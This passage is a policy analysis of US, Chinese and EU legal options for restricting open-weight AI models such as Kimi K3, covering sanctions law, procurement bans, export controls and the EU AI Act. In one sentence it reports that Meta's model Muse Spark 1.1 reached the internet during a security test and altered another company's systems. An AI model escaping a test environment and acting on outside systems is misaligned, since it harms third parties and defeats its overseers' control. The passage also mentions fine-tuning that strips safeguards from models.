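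The exception mattered in 2020, when President Trump used the act against two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop distributing them and American companies to stop providing them with hosting and other services. In September, Laurel Beeler, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the WeChat ban on First Amendment grounds. She found that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app and that the government had narrower options, such as keeping it off official devices.

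A week later Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. Nichols replied that TikTok's videos were informational materials, and that banning the service that carried them regulated them indirectly. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia used the same exception to block the remaining restrictions, in a case brought by three people who made TikTok videos.

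These rulings give K3's users limited help, because the judges protected videos that people had made and wanted others to see. When someone runs K3 on an American machine, only the weights have crossed the border, not the model's answers, so a court would have to decide whether weights are informational materials. A challenger could borrow Paradis's comparison of weights with compact discs, which Congress put on its list of informational materials. The government would argue that weights are working software, which the department has banned before. No court appears to have settled this. Judges can apply the exception without deciding whether weights are speech, which gives the challenger one advantage over the developer in a First Amendment case.

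A supply-chain rule would have the same weakness, because the 2019 order gets its authority from the same act. Lawyers defending such a rule would have to answer Nichols even if the rule never mentioned sanctions.

Sanctions on Moonshot would also raise the question of whether K3 is still the company's property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The court reasoned that the programs weren't anybody's property because nobody could alter them or exclude others from using them. Moonshot can't take back the copies of K3 that others have downloaded either, but it still claims rights in the model through its licence, which gives the government a better argument than it had over Tornado Cash.

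Just Security suggests that Anthropic could take a complaint of intellectual property theft to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. This is unlikely to work against a download, because the commission has power over imported "articles", and the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent over the internet from Pakistan to Texas, that the word means physical things. The commission might be able to block a server that arrived with K3 installed, if Anthropic could also show that distillation broke intellectual property law and not just Anthropic's terms of service.

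### The TikTok law and its non-enforcement

Congress could avoid most of these problems by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in April 2024. That law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and hosting companies from supporting it, unless its Chinese parent sold the app. It did not penalize users. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000 for each user who kept access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

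The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. Congress could impose similar duties on Hugging Face and the cloud companies, but that interest would not apply to a model running on an American machine. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions, accepts that no data then flows to China. To defend the duties in court, the government would need evidence of a different danger.

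The aftermath showed how far such a law depends on the president. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The service returned the next day, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google restored the app only in February 2025, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. Trump extended the pause several times, until a new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

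A duty on hosts can therefore take effect within hours if they expect the government to enforce it. It can stop working just as fast if the government promises not to enforce it, even though it is still law. A company that hosted a banned model under such a promise would be taking a risk, since a later administration might not honor it.

An important difference between TikTok and K3's weights is that the weights can be run without Moonshot's servers. When TikTok's servers went offline, the app stopped working even on phones that already had it.

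### Whom a ban would stop

The common objection to a ban is that it would stop only law-abiding people. Tony Peng, a reporter on Chinese AI, says published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so bad actors abroad would download them anyway. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes this view and disagrees with it. Sharing a model as large as K3 would take longer than minutes, but a few hours would make no difference to Peng's argument.

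MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers. An American ban can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses would not want to use it. Governments outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images for similar reasons, he says, although some people still break those laws.

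He is right about ordinary users. Civitai's deepfake models became harder to find after the site deleted them, even though copies survived. He is less convincing about skilled attackers, who can get K3 from ModelScope or from each other and run it on a private server. His comparison with gun control also has a limit, because a model deleted from one host, unlike a seized gun, stays in circulation through its other copies.

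Which of them is right depends mainly on what the ban is for. Some of the officials' worries were about dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China compared the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American telephone companies installed and that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. A ban on hosting would prevent much of that kind of dependence, because the companies the government wants to influence, such as banks, airlines and software companies, would comply.

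The same two committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have done little to hinder the attacker unless they relied on an American host or cloud.

MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real difficulty, and proposes that the United States and China cooperate against dangerous models, as they already do against some online crime. He would also ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, whatever their country of origin. This is much easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese models, because it would leave useful models available and give China less reason to see the policy as protectionism. But it depends on the assessment working well, even for models whose safeguards have been removed.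 MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, though a closed developer can at least withdraw its fine-tuning service when that happens.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that a ban could also make dangerous use harder to detect. If the government ended legal access without offering a supervised alternative, some users would move from cloud services that keep records to private machines, foreign providers and smuggled chips. The paper predicts that fewer would move if a monitored cloud service were available at a subsidised price, though people who wanted to avoid oversight would still leave.

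The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI services their organisations had prohibited. Prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia accelerators in under eight months. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns downloaded weights or measures how many people would secretly keep using a model after a ban. The paper's proposed remedy is chips that can prove what they are running, which would take years to spread because most existing chips lack the feature.

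The House committees found that much American use of Chinese models was hard to track even without a ban, because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that models often pass through several rounds of modification in different countries, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A ban would hide some activity that officials can see now, mainly on large clouds, but they already could not see the rest.

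Some opponents of restriction agree with MacCarthy about where to act. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't work, but that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A rule could require these firms to watch for attacks without banning any model. It would also give the government a record of use, which it would lose if users left these firms.

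### Testing without open models

The White House's August 2026 testing framework shows how completely the administration had retreated. It offers voluntary review of closed models only. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the unpublished text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", since it depends on developers who want the American government's goodwill. That argument is fair for a Chinese developer, but it doesn't explain why American open models should be exempt. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the framework, version 1.1 qualified for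 a government review because it was closed, though Meta could still switch it off, while version 1.2 was exempt even though nobody could recall its weights once they were published.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption might also help Chinese companies, because the best open models are mostly Chinese. A voluntary review delays each launch by a closed developer, and Moonshot doesn't face that delay.

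### Chips and answers instead of downloads

By autumn the government was putting more effort into making the next Chinese model harder to build. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using such chips through data centres in Thailand. The rule applies ordinary export law to sales of hardware that leaves the United States. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five more countries.

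Meanwhile, American developers were trying to protect their models' answers from distillers. In October Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that David Sacks thought such defences could reduce the need for government action. These defences cost Anthropic some revenue and probably inconvenience some honest customers, but they don't require a court ruling on weights.

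The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* said the two measures together could threaten the Chinese developers' whole approach. It was too early in December to tell, because a model released that month would have been mostly trained before either measure took effect. Another article at Just Security says export controls will buy time at best, since developers around the world now improve each other's open models. Neither measure affected K3 itself, which remained available to download.

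### Procurement bans and derivative models

Congress had restricted the use of Chinese models only in the government's own purchases. Section 1532 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year bars the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the section also deals with companies on certain government lists. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked for a ban covering more Chinese models and every federal contractor. He supported the request in his letter, Cotton (2026), by noting that large defence contractors write military software with Cursor, whose coding agent uses a Kimi model.

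Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would partly restrict Chinese models. According to Zhou, it would require the Pentagon to forbid buying, deploying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. It would also restrict derivative models, whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a banned model by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging.

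Under this definition, an American company could not make a Chinese model American by altering it. NVIDIA's four-bit copy of GLM-5.2 would be a derivative, and so would Cursor's agent if it still uses Kimi. Tests of model ancestry could help identify such derivatives, but not distilled models. If an American laboratory trained a model partly on a few thousand answers from Alibaba's Qwen, nobody could tell from the weights. The laboratory's lawyers would have to decide whether the word "substantially" in the definition covered that training.

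The Pentagon could enforce the ban without a technical test by requiring contractors to certify which models they use. A contractor that knowingly lied to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Employees who report such fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers, which gives somebody with access to the training records a reason to come forward. Contractors would then have to demand the same assurance from their software suppliers. Some suppliers would probably drop Chinese models from all their products because keeping a separate government version is expensive.

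Procurement bans also have the strongest legal basis of any measure in the K3 dispute. The government can generally choose what it buys. When Congress banned Kaspersky's products from federal systems by name, the company argued that this was punishment without trial, and a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2018. Moonshot could make the same argument against section 1651, but it would have little chance of success.

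The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would require agencies across the federal government to remove models made by "foreign entities of concern" and stop buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules. Another bill was advancing in Congress in early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This bill would address the reason businesses choose K3, provided the American models are good and cheap enough.

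Section 1651 had the clearest route to becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a new text for the House, is dated 8 December. It was still a bill then, so the wider Pentagon ban was not in force. The ban will take effect only if the final act includes it. The other two proposals will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first or attach them to a larger bill.

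## China's choice whether to keep releasing weights

Unlike the US government in the K3 dispute, the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes its weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have their staff and offices in China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is certain that officials could block a release by legal or other means. Officials tightened the export rules in autumn 2026, but the leading laboratories kept publishing weights.

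### Three ways to stop a release

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political censorship. The rules exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. Moonshot, for example, can post weights on Hugging Face for users abroad without the approval it needs to run a chatbot in Shanghai. The rules still have some effect abroad because, as Webster notes, Chinese models are released with a degree of political discipline built into their weights.

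China's export law can cover weights published abroad. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) translates it. Nobody may export technologies on the first list, and exporting those on the second, much longer list requires a licence. In 2020 the ministries added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. They first proposed a broad set of entries for large language models in October 2026.

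Officials can also tell a company informally what they want. Such an instruction can cover any release, at home or abroad, and needs no published rule, which makes the policy hard for outsiders to track. If a laboratory keeps a model closed, officials may have asked it to, or it may just want to sell access. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, well before anyone reported talks about export limits.

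### The July talks and Xi's speech

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models. According to Stratfor's *China* (2026), the talks potentially covered both closed and open-weight models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and the discussions included unreleased models (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Two weeks later the Financial Times described a broader aim of stopping important technology from moving overseas or coming under Western ownership (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026)). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials had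 not decided anything.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea with the American order to Anthropic a month earlier, because hacking ability worried both governments. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), an open release could hurt China itself. If a Chinese company openly released a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, Americans without access to Mythos could use the Chinese model to attack China, or to attack a third country that might then blame China for the release. But foreigners use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for many tasks, so cutting off new ones could badly damage China's position abroad.

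Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched K3 as an online service. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that this call was the first of four principles in the speech. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech ended with a warning about losing control of AI. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates large language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

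He also asks why officials had let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to young companies, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit laboratories short of chips, because other companies supply the computing power for many users. The State Council's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy also promotes an open-source ecosystem, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

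Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to ban open models to keep them from dissidents, though many people expect it to. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor what people post. He thinks a cyber threat to China is a more plausible reason for a clampdown. In July that threat was still moderate, since K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American hacking tests.

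### The October draft

On 16 October the two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, adds that the draft's numerical thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The United States chose the same number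 of operations for 4E091, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports a ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a model abroad. The table applies that explanation to a model on the restricted list.

| How the developer supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
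|---|---|
| Online service or app | Not an export of technology |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of technology |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Other local installation abroad | Export, needs a licence |
| First publication of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

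The Chinese draft differs from American export law on both the online use of models and the publication of weights. The US order to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of an online model as an export, while the Chinese ministry says such use is not one. American law does not clearly cover the first publication of weights, but the Chinese draft counts it as an export, so the developer has to go to the ministry before publishing.

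The ministry promises to approve open-source exports almost as soon as a developer files. That leaves too little time to test a large model by retraining and attacking it, so the licence is a weak safety check. Officials would still learn what a company was about to publish, and they could make approval harder later. The ministries plan to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops, according to the spokesperson's full answers in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

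The draft seems aimed more at keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands than at keeping dangerous weights off the internet. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one customer in Germany, but it could publish the same model to everyone with an automatic one. That difference is hard to explain as protection against hackers, and easier to explain if officials mainly fear that a foreign rival will buy a Chinese company or its best unpublished work.

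The entries on hacking could change that, depending on how officials read them. A good general model can find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, even if its developer built it for ordinary programming. The ban will hardly affect open models if officials apply it only to specialised tools, but if they apply it to any model with these abilities, it could block the export of the strongest ones, because an automatic licence presumably can't authorise a prohibited export.

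Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Public comments closed on 15 November. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the list covers their technology. To register, they give the recipient, the destination and the expected price on a form that suits a sale better than a free download.

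According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed technology abroad within a week. Yuyuan Tantian is state-linked and has an interest in making the process look easy, but other releases support the claim that publication could continue. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Moonshot may have cut that model's hacking data because of the draft, but it had just as much reason to do so because of its American critics.

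### Who depends on the next release

Some analysts expect China to close its best models anyway. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argued two weeks before the draft that the most powerful ones were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Uren had reached a similar view in July because he doubted Beijing would tolerate increasingly dangerous models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear soon, but would no longer assume that every future release will be open.

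CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the October draft as a potential shift in Chinese policy and considers the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run AI without relying on foreign suppliers. Figures from a related index, compiled by two CNAS researchers and the author of the newsletter consensusdrift, suggest how many governments such a shift could affect. The newsletter's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Of these 40, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half rely at least partly on weights somebody else published.

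Meta, Mistral and others outside China have also published weights, but DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide, according to CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. It warns Europeans that adopting the Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that Chinese models handled over half of the world's tokens in February 2026. That figure overstates how much use would be affected if China stopped releasing weights, because much of it presumably goes through online services, which the draft does not cover.

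If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, a ministry or company that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it. It would not get the next version, though, and would probably want a replacement within a year or so. By Raschka's count in December, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the leading closed models than K3.1 Pro was. If Chinese releases had stopped then, users would have waited about three months for an American open model to match K3.1 Pro in general ability, assuming American developers kept up their pace. The wait could have been longer if those developers, facing less competition, had published less of their best work.

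### What a worldwide limit would need

A limit on the developer can work only for unpublished models. The Chinese draft reflects this by excluding technology that is already public. The limit also needs the agreement of the government where the developer is based. If China had stopped its laboratories from publishing in December 2026, K3.1 Pro would have remained available, and American developers could still have published a better model. If the United States had acted alone, the next advance would probably have come from China.

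Together, the two governments could have delayed the release of more capable open weights until a developer in another country caught up. France, where Mistral publishes weights, is an obvious candidate. Developers elsewhere could also have caught up faster by distilling the closed American and Chinese services. A worldwide limit would therefore need only the few countries with capable developers to sign, though more countries would join that list as training became cheaper.

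Each government would also have to make its companies guard unpublished weights, since LLaMA and Miqu both leaked from people who had permission to use them. The Chinese draft leaves a gap by exempting lightweight models on users' own devices abroad, because a skilled user may be able to extract the weights from such a device.

Compliance with a limit on releasing weights would be unusually easy to observe, because a downloadable model is public from its first day, whereas a government can hide a training run. An anonymous upload would be harder to attribute, because the developer could claim that somebody had stolen the files. Tests of model ancestry could link the upload to a known model but couldn't show who had uploaded it.

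### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had already agreed that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's account of the talks mentions no agreement about open weights. As the September summit opened, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention.

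There are some reasons to expect agreement. Both governments used or proposed export controls in 2026 because they feared AI hacking, and criminals could use a strong open model to attack either country. When it presented the October draft, the Chinese ministry said it wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control. Releasing a model's weights is about the clearest case of proliferation, so American negotiators could raise it as part of China's own agenda.

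The danger may also grow quickly. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, an open model as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Webster thinks such a threat could persuade Beijing to put control first.

The main obstacle is that a joint limit would hurt China much more than the United States. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models and would gain customers if Chinese weights disappeared, while Chinese laboratories would lose their best way of reaching foreign users. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", as Uren reports. Tighter American chip controls give Chinese laboratories more reason to release weights, because a laboratory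 that can't get enough chips to serve foreign customers can still let them run the model themselves. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for looser chip controls in return, which Washington has been moving away from.

Neither government was holding back its own developers. The White House had left open models out of its August testing framework, and China's draft would give them automatic licences. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. More American releases would make it harder for Washington to ask Beijing to release less, though safer models would at least do less harm.

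A smaller agreement seems more likely than a shared ban. Each government could have its developers' strongest models tested for hacking ability before publication. If a result was dangerous, it could warn the other government through the incident channel. China's registration system already gives officials some notice of a release, although they would need more time than an automatic licence allows. The United States would first have to require its open-weight developers to give notice.

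## Three laws that open-source groups pressed to change

A law that makes open-weight developers test their models or give notice of a release has to suit very different publishers, from a company like Moonshot to a group of volunteers without an office. Since 2023, open-source groups have cited these differences to argue for changes to two European laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and to a California bill, SB 1047. They got part of what they wanted each time, but they had powerful allies, so it is often hard to tell how much of a change they caused.

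### Foundation models in the AI Act

In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI systems with risky uses, such as choosing whom to hire. A developer who only published a model would have no duties unless somebody built it into such a system. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend many of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, including open-source projects. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", which people can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's version exempted non-commercial open-source components from the Act, but not foundation models.

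EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, responded together in July with EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which argues that Parliament had designed its rules for large companies with closed commercial products. Individuals owned nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub at the time, and large technology companies owned only two. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat such projects as commercial products.

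Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to run a quality management system, involve independent experts, record energy use and keep documents for ten years. A volunteer project often has no final product to set quality standards against, and can't afford staff who know the law. It usually trains on somebody else's machines, and EleutherAI found that its cloud providers treated some energy figures as proprietary. EleutherAI had also spent nearly three years as an informal group, with no legal entity that could keep the documents.

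The groups also argued that openness helps outsiders find faults. Their best example was Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and tended to sexualise women. Because LAION had published the training dataset, a reporter was able to find images in it that encouraged this. The example is good evidence for publishing data but weaker evidence for publishing weights, and most open-weight developers keep their data private.

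The paper made five requests, with mixed results in the final Act, which became law in 2024.

| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Explains the term only in a recital, an introductory note that doesn't bind anyone |
| Don't regulate developers for publishing in a public repository | Refused for general-purpose models, which keep some duties |
| Create an AI Office that works with open developers | Created, inside the Commission |
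| Allow limited real-world testing during research | Refused |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones above a threshold | Adopted in outline |

### What the exemption covers

The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and gives their developers four basic duties. They must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data to qualify, although the groups' best evidence for openness had depended on that data.

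An ordinary open model is therefore exempt from all four requirements that had worried the volunteers. In one respect the Act is more lenient than their own proposal, which would have required documentation and a risk assessment for every foundation model on the market. But the groups hadn't wanted posting a model in a repository to count as putting it on the market, and under the Act it does.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per token for each weight in use. More than 1,200 researchers built BLOOM, the groups' main example of open collaboration. By that estimate, training it took about 4 × 10^23 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at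 a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, so K3 is very probably above the threshold.

A developer above the threshold must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protecting it from theft has little point once the weights are public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that a developer can hardly monitor an open model after release. It emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model.

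K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption even if it were below the threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence, and Moonshot requires this of larger companies that sell access to models. The exemption mostly helps the small research projects that asked for it.

The two levels of duty closely match the six groups' fifth request, but Parliament had already accepted the principle of an open-source exemption before the groups wrote their position paper. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models altogether. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were lobbying too. Negotiators needed votes from those three governments, among the EU's largest, and probably worried more about them than about a position paper. The groups more likely influenced details,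 such as a recital stating that posting a component in an open repository doesn't count as making money from it.

### Critics of the exemption

Some critics thought any exemption was a mistake. *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) quotes an expert who said open source was incompatible with safe deployment because nobody could easily take responsibility for misuse. That claim is too sweeping for small research models, but it fairly describes the problem with powerful ones.

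Özcan and colleagues worry about a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous checks and open models of similar ability face few. They compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company had flagged as potentially helpful to weapon-makers, with an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. DeepSeek released that version with minimal constraints. The comparison shows that two developers could make very different decisions about similar models without anyone checking either. It doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

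The Act addresses part of this criticism by ending the exemption once a model reaches the computing-power threshold. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a specialised biology model may need far less of it than a chatbot. The Commission can designate such a model only if it counts as general-purpose.

Modified copies are a larger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI published it. The people who made them would normally have no duties under these rules, so protection depends on whether the original developer prepared for such changes before release.

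### What a recall can do to downloaded weights

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the basic duties. The Commission does not appear to have announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall by early December 2026.

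The Act defines recall only for AI systems, where it means returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a closed model can switch it off, but a user who returned downloaded weights could keep a copy.

A recall of K3 could still have some effect. Moonshot could take down its own pages, stop serving the model in Europe and tell known customers to stop using it. Businesses with auditors would probably comply. Ending everyone's permission to use a model would be harder. Moonshot wrote its own licence, but many developers use standard ones such as Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission irrevocably.

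Article 93 also applies only to the model's provider. The Commission could tell Moonshot to delete its page on Hugging Face, but would need another law to make Hugging Face delete copies that other people had uploaded. If Moonshot refused, the Commission could fine it, though collecting the fine from a company with few assets in Europe might take years.

The power to restrict a model is more useful before the weights are released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It usually knows this before training ends because it plans how much computing power it will use. The Commission could then ask for tests while the developer still holds the only copy. But a restriction on the European market wouldn't stop the developer from publishing the weights elsewhere, and Europeans could download them from there.

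### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities for several years and report any that attackers are exploiting. The Commission's 2022 proposal exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and EleutherAI and its partners cited this exemption as a precedent for the AI Act.

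The foundations that look after widely used open-source software were much less satisfied. The proposal suggested that charging for technical support could make an activity commercial, and many open-source projects fund themselves through support, training or sponsorship. The Python Software Foundation, which maintains the Python programming language, feared it could become liable for products containing Python code, even though it had never sold them. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and others complained in an open letter that lawmakers hadn't properly consulted them and that the law would discourage open-source work. The foundations wanted the duties to fall on companies that sell finished products.

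The final law, adopted in October 2024, created a new category for them, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Individual contributors are not stewards.

A steward has to do much less than a manufacturer:

- It must write and follow a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities.
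- It must cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy if they ask with good reason.
- It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities if it is involved in developing the software, and serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

Authorities can require a steward to correct its failings but can't fine it. A company that builds the software into a product must check that the software is secure and report any vulnerability it finds to whoever maintains it. Manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026, but the article on stewards doesn't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works.

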